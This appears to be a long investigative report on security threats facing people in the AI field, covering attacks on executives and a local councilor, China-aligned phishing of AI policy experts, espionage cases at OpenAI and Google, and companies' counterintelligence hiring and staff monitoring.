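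When a company has many millions of customers, some will be furious, drunk, joking or ill, and they can type threats to its chatbot at any hour. Anthropic also keeps a written record of threats that a shop assistant would have forgotten. The number of police reports is therefore a poor measure of how violent the opposition to AI has become. The lobby incident and the post about children are more worrying than most of the chats, because the man in the lobby had already got past the door and the post targeted people whose only connection to the company was a parent who worked there.

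### Who gets a bodyguard

Until a few years ago, few American technology executives asked for guards. In 2025, nearly 40% of the leading technology companies reported spending on executives' security, up from about 27% four years earlier, according to Il Post. Companies now also pay to protect managers known for their central role in building new AI systems.

The increase can't be a response to events in the spring of 2026, because the figures end before then. A more likely cause is the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024, which frightened boards in every industry. The figures also count only companies that disclosed spending, and others may pay for guards without reporting it. American companies must report executives' benefits only if their shares are publicly traded, and Anthropic's were not until November 2026.

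Most employees will never have a bodyguard. They rely on front-desk staff and on advice such as OpenAI's about badges and logos. That advice helps outside the office but not at home, where the most serious attack took place. Moreno-Gama's document allegedly contained home addresses, which many websites sell for a few dollars. Paying a service to remove every employee's address from these sites would cost far less than protecting one chief executive, and it would not require the company to monitor protesters.

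### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Within hours of Moreno-Gama's arrest, people were arguing about whether campaigners shared the blame. Some online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI condemned the attack and described its connection with him in *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). According to the statement, he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events.

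These facts come from PauseAI itself, but it would have been foolish to invent them while the FBI was investigating. PauseAI also disclosed in its statement that, after the attack, a moderator who was banning Moreno-Gama began to delete his messages, as was standard, until colleagues realized that investigators might want them. A group with something to hide would probably have left out such an embarrassing detail.

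His messages elsewhere were apparently less careful. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had called online for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing Thompson. But his lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures, according to Newsday. Both accounts may be true if his views were changing or his mental state was deteriorating.

Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, had argued long before April that predictions of extinction invite violence. Their argument doesn't depend on PauseAI having told anyone to attack. Campaigners say that a few companies, run by well-known people, are likely to kill everyone soon, and often add that governments are failing to act. A listener who believes all this, and who is desperate or unwell, may conclude that killing an executive is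 self-defense on behalf of humanity. If enough people hear the message, a few will reason this way, even if the speaker repeatedly says that violence is wrong.

PauseAI replies that frightened people will look for something to do, and that an organized movement gives them petitions and marches. Without one, it says, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. It also calls critics who use the attack against the whole movement opportunistic. Some may be, but their motives don't affect whether their argument is right.

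The critics' logic is correct, but it applies to far more people than campaigners. A frightened reader is at least as likely to have picked up the idea from a famous chief executive as from a Discord server. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Il Post notes that executives spent years predicting upheaval and even apocalypse, and that this probably fed the fear and resentment they now face. They have only recently begun to sound reassuring.

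If advanced AI might really kill everyone, people need to hear about it, even though some will react badly. Doctors don't stop warning about a dangerous drug because somebody might attack its manufacturer. But speakers can fairly be asked not to call employees murderers, as a Stop AI protester did on a conference stage, and to explain why violence would fail. If someone killed a chief executive, the company would still have its staff and computers, and would appoint a replacement within a week. Governments would also be less willing to listen to anyone who shared the killer's fears.

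PauseAI's claim that it channels fear into peaceful action is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how often people turn violent inside such groups with how often equally frightened people do so outside them, and nobody has those figures. Moreno-Gama allegedly carried out an attack despite having had access to PauseAI's community for two years. But he had barely taken part, and a moderator can tell little from one odd message by a stranger. Stop AI's members knew Kirchner well enough to notice the change in him within days, and they told the police. Groups that meet in person may therefore be safer than large open chat servers, where almost nobody knows anyone.

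The attack also harms peaceful campaigners. Craig Missakian, the United States attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. That would be a reasonable label for a firebombing. But some police analysts had already applied similar labels to people who complain about data centers, and a terrorism case involving an anti-AI manifesto will make those labels seem more justified than they are. Volunteers who run small groups' chat servers also now have to wonder whether a newcomer who makes strange jokes might turn violent.

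### The councilor in Indianapolis

The shooting at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis came four days before the attack on Altman's home. Gibson is one of the local officials who vote on where data centers go, a third group at risk besides campaigners and AI company employees. Unless the "No Data Centers" note was meant to mislead, the motive was opposition to a data center project.

The shooting is some evidence against the view that talk of extinction is the main source of the danger. People can hate a data center without believing that AI will end the world, and a dispute over land, noise or an electric bill was apparently enough for someone to fire at an occupied house. Gibson would be no safer if Weiss-Blatt's critique persuaded every campaigner to stop mentioning extinction.

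He is also easier to reach than most of the people on Moreno-Gama's alleged list. A city councilor holds public meetings, lives among the people who are angry with him, and has no corporate security team to monitor forums for him. OpenAI could lock its doors and tell its employees to stay inside, but a council that shut the public out of a zoning vote would probably break open-meetings law.

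## Phishing of AI policy experts and AI company employees by China-aligned hackers

In July 2026, hackers posing first as a former White House official and then as a well-known economist wrote to American experts on AI policy and tried to get into their online accounts. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the email security company Proofpoint, attributes the campaign to a China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets. There is no public evidence that the hackers got into any of their accounts, but a successful break-in might well not have become public.

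### An invitation to give advice

The emails began on July 8, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026). At first they appeared to come from Lynne Parker, who used to be principal deputy director of the White House's science policy office. Later ones used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The sender invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.

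The first email contained no harmful link, so spam filters and careful readers had little to detect. People who replied got a second email with a link to a fake Microsoft login page. The page passed whatever the victim typed to the real Microsoft site, so the login worked normally, while the hackers kept a copy of the session. This method would have worked even if the victim had to enter a one-time code sent to their phone.

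The approach suited its targets because policy experts regularly hear from strangers who want their opinion, and they gain influence by accepting some of these requests. An expert who never answered unexpected emails would be safe from this trick but would also miss genuine invitations to join committees.

TA419 had tried something similar in February, posing as a senior Anthropic employee to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). Military use of Claude was hotly debated at the time, so an analyst might easily have believed that someone at Anthropic wanted an outside opinion.

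The public accounts contain no evidence that the hackers had broken into Anthropic. They needed only a name and a believable email address to impersonate an employee. Think tanks may now mistake that employee's genuine messages for fakes.

### Did anyone lose an account?

Proofpoint would not name the targets. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne, identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a center on media, technology and democracy at Penn. "Parker" had invited Engler to join a new AI policy project. He said the invitation "felt slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field about it, and realized he was dealing with an impostor.

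Parker told Reuters that she knew of two people, including Engler, who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. Their accounts confirm, independently of Proofpoint, that somebody sent these emails, but don't help identify the sender. Parker said Chinese involvement made sense because the two countries are competing over AI. That is a view about motive, and she had no special knowledge of the hackers.

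There is good evidence that the hackers attempted the phishing, but what happened to the other targets is unknown. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) notes that Proofpoint did not identify any victims or say whether the hackers had compromised any accounts.

Proofpoint may not know whether the hackers got into anyone's email. A company that filters email can see the messages, the links in them and when they arrived, but it can't normally see whether someone typed a password into a website. The records of what happened next belong to Microsoft and the victim's employer. Proofpoint may also know more than it published, since few think tanks would want a supplier to announce that hackers had read their email.

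Proofpoint's count of targets has the same limitation. It would probably have missed an expert who received the invitation at a personal address or whose employer uses another email security supplier, so "fewer than ten" is best read as the number Proofpoint found. The full list may not have been much longer, though, because such specific messages suggest that the sender chose the recipients carefully.

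Companies that investigate break-ins can say more about the damage. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes a separate report that Cisco's security researchers published the day before Proofpoint's. Cisco identified 16 organizations in eight Asian countries that hackers had targeted or affected, and counted about 350 compromised machines. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of the accounts that TA419 tried to enter.

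### How analysts decided that the hackers were China-aligned

AsiaOne reports that Proofpoint based its attribution on the hackers' software, the internet infrastructure they used and the people they targeted. These three kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

The software alone is weak evidence of who the hackers were, because the false login page used a modified version of a free phishing tool that anyone can download. The code they added to track each victim's progress through the login is more informative. If the same code turned up in another attack, the attackers would probably be the same people, or at least share a supplier.

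The group's infrastructure helps identify it in a similar way. Mark Kelly, the Proofpoint analyst quoted by Markovic, said the group usually registers its web addresses through one particular company, hides its servers behind one particular service, and chooses names that resemble file-sharing sites. Thousands of innocent customers use the same company and service, but a combination of ordinary habits can still identify a group fairly well. For example, if one phishing campaign in 20 shared each of these three habits, and the habits were independent, only one in 8,000 would share all three by chance. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the calculation overstates the case because criminals copy one another.

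This evidence shows that the same people probably ran several campaigns, but not which country they work for. Their choice of targets is better evidence of that. Since at least April 2025, TA419 has tried to steal passwords from people at think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. It has also registered web addresses that imitate those of the Heritage Foundation, the World Economic Forum, the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association and the office of Japan's defense minister.

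Probably few clients would want all of that. An ordinary criminal would look for richer targets. North Korea also spies on Japan, but it has less reason to care about American export controls on AI or Japan's relations with Taiwan. China is the best fit. However, another government could in principle choose the same targets, and a hired group could work for more than one client.

If analysts conclude that a group is Chinese partly because it targets people China would want to spy on, it is circular to use the group's behavior as independent evidence that China spies on those people. The attribution to China is probably right, but evidence unrelated to the targets would make it considerably stronger.

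Proofpoint calls the group "China-aligned" and considers it likely that the campaigns feed Chinese intelligence gathering on US AI policy but, as Otto points out, it does not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. Some headlines went further, with Markovic's calling the hackers "Chinese spies" and Greig's naming "AI firms" as the targets, although the people Greig describes worked at universities, think tanks and law firms.

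No one has publicly linked TA419 to a named company, unlike TA415, another Chinese group that Proofpoint tracks. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, TA415 operates out of Chengdu as a private government contractor named Chengdu 404 Network Technology. Proofpoint's report was the first public one on TA419, so the attribution of TA419 rested on a single firm's analysis when the report appeared.

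AI companies sometimes have evidence that email filters can't provide. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for using AI to support phishing and write scripts. Their activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which is much less likely to be a coincidence than using the same web host.

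### What China says

The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters about TA419. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. When US officials accused Chinese hackers of impersonating a member of Congress in 2025, China replied that such claims were meant to distract from America's own aggressive actions, SecurityWeek reported.

A general denial is weak evidence either way, because a government would issue one whether or not it was responsible. China can reasonably complain that the public record is one-sided, since Proofpoint is an American company with many American customers and seems unlikely to publish a report exposing a phishing campaign by US intelligence. That is a good reason not to use reports like this one to compare how much the two countries spy, but it has little bearing on who wrote to Engler.

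### SweetSpecter and OpenAI's staff in 2024

Hackers had used a similar approach on AI company employees two years earlier. In May 2024, Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had emailed fewer than ten people tied to one "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization", according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The hackers sent an AI-themed message from a free email account and tried to install malicious software on the recipients' devices. "Chinese-speaking" is an even weaker description than "China-aligned", since many Chinese speakers have no connection to the Chinese government.

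In October that year, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group had targeted its employees. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that the hackers posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer support emails to staff. OpenAI called the group SweetSpecter, as Proofpoint had, and said the attempt failed. Proofpoint's May report did not name the targeted organization, so the two companies may have described the same emails or separate attempts by one group.

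SweetSpecter and TA419 both wrote to people whose jobs require them to answer strangers, such as support workers who read customers' complaints and policy experts who consider invitations. Malicious software on an OpenAI employee's computer might have exposed whatever that person was working on, possibly including unreleased research, whereas a policy expert's account is more likely to contain draft papers, calendars and private discussions with officials.

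OpenAI could also examine its own systems and tell the public that the attack had failed. By contrast, a professor who clicked on the July link would have had to notice the problem, report it to the university's IT department, and hope that someone there could recognize a foreign intelligence operation.

The two known campaigns involved different groups and very few people, which is too little evidence to establish that China-aligned hackers are moving from stealing technology to spying on policy. Proofpoint said the 2026 targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone", but it did not say that interest in technology had declined. Foreign intelligence services also have other ways to obtain a company's secrets, including recruiting insiders.

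### Why go after policy experts?

According to Proofpoint, the targets included "experts working on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy". Such experts often hear about a policy before it is public, because officials ask for their advice or show them drafts. A Chinese company that learned early about planned restrictions on AI chips could order more chips before the restrictions took effect. Even when an expert knows nothing secret, their email may show which officials disagree and which objections the government is taking seriously.

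Hackers could also use an expert's account to deceive other people. TA419 had to pretend to be Parker, and Engler noticed that something was wrong. If the hackers had controlled a real expert's account, they could have written from the correct address, continued an existing conversation and sent the link to people who had good reason to trust it.

Experts outside government are probably also easier to hack than officials. Someone who leaves the White House for a university keeps many of the same contacts but loses the federal security team, and a small think tank may have one person looking after all its computers. But TA419 also targets defense contractors and law firms, many of which spend heavily on security, so it seems to choose people mainly for what they know.

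In the summer of 2025, during trade negotiations between the US and China, suspected Chinese hackers posed as John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on competition with China. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that they wrote to government agencies, business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. In what appears to be the same campaign, which Proofpoint attributed to TA415, the hackers also posed as the US-China Business Council (The Hacker News, 2025).

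Other governments' hackers do this too. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that Iran-aligned hackers routinely pose as journalists or scholars to get sensitive information from foreign policy experts, and that a North Korean group has approached think tanks and academics while pretending to be reporters. AI policy experts therefore now face a risk that specialists in trade, defense and diplomacy have long faced. Proofpoint sees TA419's interest in AI as an extension of the group's earlier work on those subjects, and expects the group to keep impersonating real experts.

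The available defenses take fairly little effort. Proofpoint recommends login methods such as passkeys, which work only on the genuine website, so a victim can't give one to a fake site. It also advises people to verify unexpected approaches through a different channel. Engler did roughly that by asking around. Parker could have quickly exposed the fake committee if a recipient had phoned her, though most people would be reluctant to call a former senior official to check whether an invitation is real.

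### Have hackers phished campaigners in this way?

No group that campaigns against AI development appears in the published accounts of TA419 or SweetSpecter, possibly because China has little interest in such groups. PauseAI publishes its demands and announces its protests, so a spy could learn most of its plans from its website. Residents who oppose a data center know very little about national AI strategy.

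This argument is weaker for campaigners who work on legislation. Encode's staff discussed California's AI safety bill with legislators while it was being negotiated, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to see their messages. A foreign government trying to predict American regulation might want them for similar reasons. ControlAI, which lobbies members of the British Parliament, could similarly interest anyone trying to predict British policy.

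Security firms might also fail to notice an attack on a campaign group. A volunteer organization with little money is unlikely to pay for commercial email protection, and many of its members probably use free personal accounts. The companies that provide those accounts can detect some attacks, but an outside firm such as Proofpoint would usually not see them. A volunteer whose password was stolen might blame an ordinary scammer and never tell anyone.

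Even if a security firm noticed phishing of campaigners, its report might not mention campaigning. Proofpoint described the targets by type of employer and withheld their names. A similar report would probably list David Krueger, the professor who founded Evitable, as a university target, and could list a policy nonprofit such as Encode as a think tank.

The Cisco investigation is some evidence that hackers may consider activists worth targeting. Greig reports that Cisco's researchers first came across the campaign in March 2026, while investigating phishing aimed at Taiwan's "academic, think tank, and civil society policy community". But Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than protests outside OpenAI do, so this doesn't suggest that PauseAI's volunteers should expect the same treatment. Campaigners who draft bills or meet legislators have the most reason to be careful, because their inboxes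 are the most similar to a policy expert's.

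## Foreign intelligence services and AI company employees

A government that wants an AI company's secrets can hack the company's network, recruit an employee or get one of its own people hired. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The judge who later granted him bail said prosecutors had no case for Saudi espionage, although some commentators had taken the arrest as proof of it. In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, but a judge threw out its finding that he meant to help China's government. No publicly known court case has conclusively shown that a foreign intelligence service recruited an employee of a leading AI developer.

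### Why recruit a person?

A thief who copies a model's weights may still not learn how to build the next model, because researchers carry much of that knowledge in their heads. An employee can also tell a foreign engineer which stolen documents matter, and can log in without triggering alarms that might stop an outsider. Even an office worker who knows no research secrets can let somebody into the building.

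Recruitment is slow, though, and the target may go to the FBI. A government would probably try hacking first if it were easy, and it may be. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* describes assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 on a security scale from RAND, a research institute. In 2024, RAND defined Level 3 as security that would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and reserved Levels 4 and 5 for defense against capable governments. If the assessments are right, China may not need a recruit at either company. As the companies improve their network security, their employees will become more attractive targets.

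### How an approach begins

In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), former FBI counterintelligence operative Eric O'Neill says recruiters rarely start by asking for secrets. They may meet the target at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. He lists warning signs such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive work, and encouragement to keep secrets.

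A well-documented example comes from aviation. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name to arrange for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing. Xu later asked the engineer for technical documents. By then GE and the FBI knew about the approach, and the engineer helped lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

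Paid consulting can work the same way. The first fee is for a general report that anyone could have written, and the next is for something more specific. By the third, the employee is keeping a secret from their employer, and the recruiter can threaten to reveal it.

Fake recruiters use professional networking sites because members list their employers and skills there. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in 2023 that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Most of those people probably ignored the message or never realized who had sent it, so the figure is a poor measure of how many spies China recruited.

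A government can also put pressure on an employee's relatives who live under its control. Police might visit an engineer's parents and ask how their daughter is getting on in California, and she would understand the visit as a threat even if the police made no explicit one. No such case at an AI company is publicly known, but any victims would have good reason to keep quiet.

Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it, and warned that state-backed groups and competitors might pressure staff after they joined (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Companies list even remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened, and inventing events in a filing risks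 serious legal trouble.

North Korea is the best-known source of such applicants. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had pleaded guilty, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The workers' main aim was to earn salaries for the North Korean government, but people hired this way can also copy company files. An applicant who uses a false name isn't necessarily working for a foreign government. The man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees had also applied for a job under a false name.

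### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to join meetings there. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

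He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

The evidence that he made recordings looks strong, though it has not been tested at trial. Investigators say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, listen live and encrypt the memory card. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that they found dozens of recordings, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no sign he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It did not mention conversations, though executives discuss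 plans and unreleased research in that room.

If prosecutors prove this, Alfozan successfully spied on AI company employees, whoever wanted the recordings. The evidence that he made them for Saudi Arabia is much weaker. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI program in the kingdom. The royal wrote in May, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", and Alfozan replied "100". Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said not until his stock vested.

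These messages read more like those of a pushy employer than of someone running a spy. An intelligence officer with a source inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay there, but the royal wanted him to leave. An engineer on his way to a Saudi program might still collect recordings to make himself more useful there. He might also have wanted an advantage inside OpenAI, or have been very curious. Prosecutors have not published a message in which anyone asked him to record a meeting.

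The family's travel looks more suspicious. Prosecutors say Alfozan had booked a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and that the Saudi government paid for tickets for his wife and baby son. After that flight fell through, a Saudi military officer booked them on a business-class flight to Qatar. The defense says the officer is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. Alfozan was about to start parental leave, which could explain the trip, but not why a government would pay for tickets.

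The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover his whole bail. Judge Alex Tse asked whether it would still do so if bail were $10 million, and compared the offer to a "blank check". The offer is better evidence that he might flee than that he was a spy, because the Saudi government also helps citizens accused of ordinary crimes. In 2016 it provided bail money for a student charged over a fatal hit-and-run in Oregon, who disappeared before his trial.

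Tse first kept Alfozan in jail, then allowed his release on November 24 with an ankle monitor and a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense wrongly assumed the investigation was complete, Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports.

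Federal prosecutors asked a judge the next day to send him back to jail, and the court scheduled a hearing for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to start in January 2027 (凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026)). For now he is charged with bugging a room, and calling him a Saudi spy goes beyond that charge.

### Linwei Ding and the difference between a thief and a recruit

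The most thoroughly tested case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence summarized in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own AI company. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

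In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls, whereas intent to benefit anyone other than the owner is enough for trade secret theft. They relied partly on his application to a Chinese government talent plan, in which he promised to help China reach an "international level" of computing power.

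Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description plausibly fits the talent plan application too. A founder who needs money may promise to serve national goals because such promises help win funding, much as American startups play up their interest in defense when the Pentagon offers grants.

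The theft convictions stand, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned his company, a Chinese investment firm and three entities linked to that firm. The sanctions don't contradict Chhabria, because the law the department used covers significant theft of American trade secrets whether or not a foreign government is involved.

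An employee is a recruit if someone working for a government persuades, pays or forces them to steal. Ding seems instead to have acted on his own initiative and looked for backers. According to the 2024 indictment, the startup's chief executive began emailing him about the job in June 2022, after his first uploads. A government can still gain from such a thief without contacting him, and Google's loss is the same. Warning staff about suspicious strangers would not have stopped Ding, but noticing his uploads in the first month might have.

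### Other cases

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. The company said the hacker had not reached the systems where it builds its models, and it believed the culprit was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Apparently no outside investigator tested that conclusion. The incident strongly suggests that employees' informal conversations contain information worth stealing, but it is very weak evidence that any government was trying to steal it.

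In February 2026 federal agents arrested three engineers from San Jose over the alleged theft of trade secrets from Google and other companies (KTVU's *Three engineers charged with allegedly stealing Google trade secrets* (2026)). Prosecutors say two of them took hundreds of files, including secrets about the processors in Google's Pixel phones. Google cut off access for one of the two, Samaneh Ghandali, in August 2023 after its security systems flagged her. L'Orient Today reports that a device associated with her opened the files during a trip to Iran that December. This does not show that she gave them to the Iranian government, and neither outlet describes a request from an Iranian official.

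Twitter provides a clearer example of recruitment. *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged in Saudi Government Spy Plot* (Burnson, 2019) reported charges against two former employees who had allegedly looked up personal information about Saudi dissidents for the kingdom. One left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. A jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The Saudis wanted information about Twitter's users rather than its technology. People tell chatbots far more private things than they post on social media, so support and safety staff who can read conversations could be as useful to some governments as a leading researcher.

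In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after admitting an affair with an executive of another company. Ma reports that US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. China denies espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think anyone compromised company secrets or national security. The officials' claim rests partly on surveillance, which suggests that senior people in the AI industry may interest American intelligence agencies as well as Chinese ones.

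### Hiring former spies

On November 24, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. According to Constantin's summary of the article, the newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI now has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

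Ma gives figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI went from nine to 22 in a year. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Both companies have been growing fast, so they would have hired more security staff even if the danger had stayed the same. Still, they are worried enough to spend millions of dollars a year on this work.

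People who describe the threat publicly tend to profit from it. The chief executive of Strider, who told the Financial Times that governments target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, sells intelligence about such threats. Christopher Falkenberg, who says AI companies can't find enough experienced people, runs a risk management firm. They may be right, and few people without a commercial interest know much about the subject. But the companies' spending is better evidence of concern than what suppliers say. Neither shows how many employees foreign agents have approached.

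### What protection costs the staff

*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes the tools that OpenAI expects a senior security investigator to know. Some detect sensitive data leaving the company. Others flag changes in an employee's normal behaviour, for example when an engineer who never works at night starts opening files at 3 a.m. Such a change may be a sign of spying, or it may have an innocent cause, such as a new baby. The investigator also interviews people and works with the human resources and legal departments. Security officers quoted in the article recommend checks on employees' backgrounds, social ties and finances, and even lie detector tests.

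There is a good case for some of this. A single employee could give away research that cost billions of dollars, and automated monitoring reportedly caught Ghandali. Better monitoring might also have caught Ding, who, according to his indictment, avoided detection by pasting text into a notes app on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. Lie detectors are much harder to defend, because they mostly measure nervousness, and a worried immigrant may well be more nervous than a trained agent. A company can also use monitoring to find out which employees talk to journalists.

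Employees born in China have the most to lose. The strongest argument for watching them more closely is that even loyal employees could be pressured, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with its intelligence services and many of these employees have parents there. But a company that treated them all as suspects would be investigating a large share of its best staff. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Such a policy would also have missed Alfozan, who is Saudi, and Abouammo, who was a US citizen.

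In 2018, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative to fight economic espionage, and soon extended it to academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding. Guo, Aloe and Hao, who investigated it for MIT Technology Review in 2021, found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because many cases were still open or involved people in China whom American courts couldn't reach. But prosecutors also dropped several cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest.

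The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had seen no sign of biased decisions, but accepted that the program had created a harmful perception that prosecutors used a lower standard for people with ties to China. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 US academics of Chinese descent that winter and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving does so. Even so, the program gave some leading experts in the technology it was meant to keep out of China a reason to move there.

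AI companies could make a similar mistake with less chance of anyone correcting it, because an engineer whose manager quietly keeps her off an important project may never learn why, whereas a court could clear a professor whom prosecutors had wrongly charged. Public pressure may also push companies toward this mistake. Two days after prosecutors announced the charge against Alfozan, the conservative site Hot Air published Sexton (2026), *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, whose summary said that OpenAI had uncovered a spy.

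Limits on access are fairer, and probably more effective. A company can keep fewer copies of its weights, require two people to approve any large transfer, and search executive meeting rooms every week. These rules apply equally to an engineer from Shanghai and one from Ohio, and they also work against a thief who acts on their own initiative. They don't protect an employee whose family is under threat. She needs someone at work she can tell, and she is unlikely to tell anyone if she expects the security team to take away her access.

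## Employees who criticize their employer

An employer can frighten a critic without breaking any law. The monitoring that AI companies use against spies can also show them which employees talk to outsiders. OpenAI used to make departing employees choose between keeping their stake in the company and being free to criticize it, and stopped after the practice became public. In the fall of 2026 it fired three safety employees. One of them says they were fired for putting safety first, which OpenAI denies, and neither side has published enough to establish the reason. There is no good evidence for claims that an AI company has hacked or killed a critic.

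### OpenAI's exit agreements

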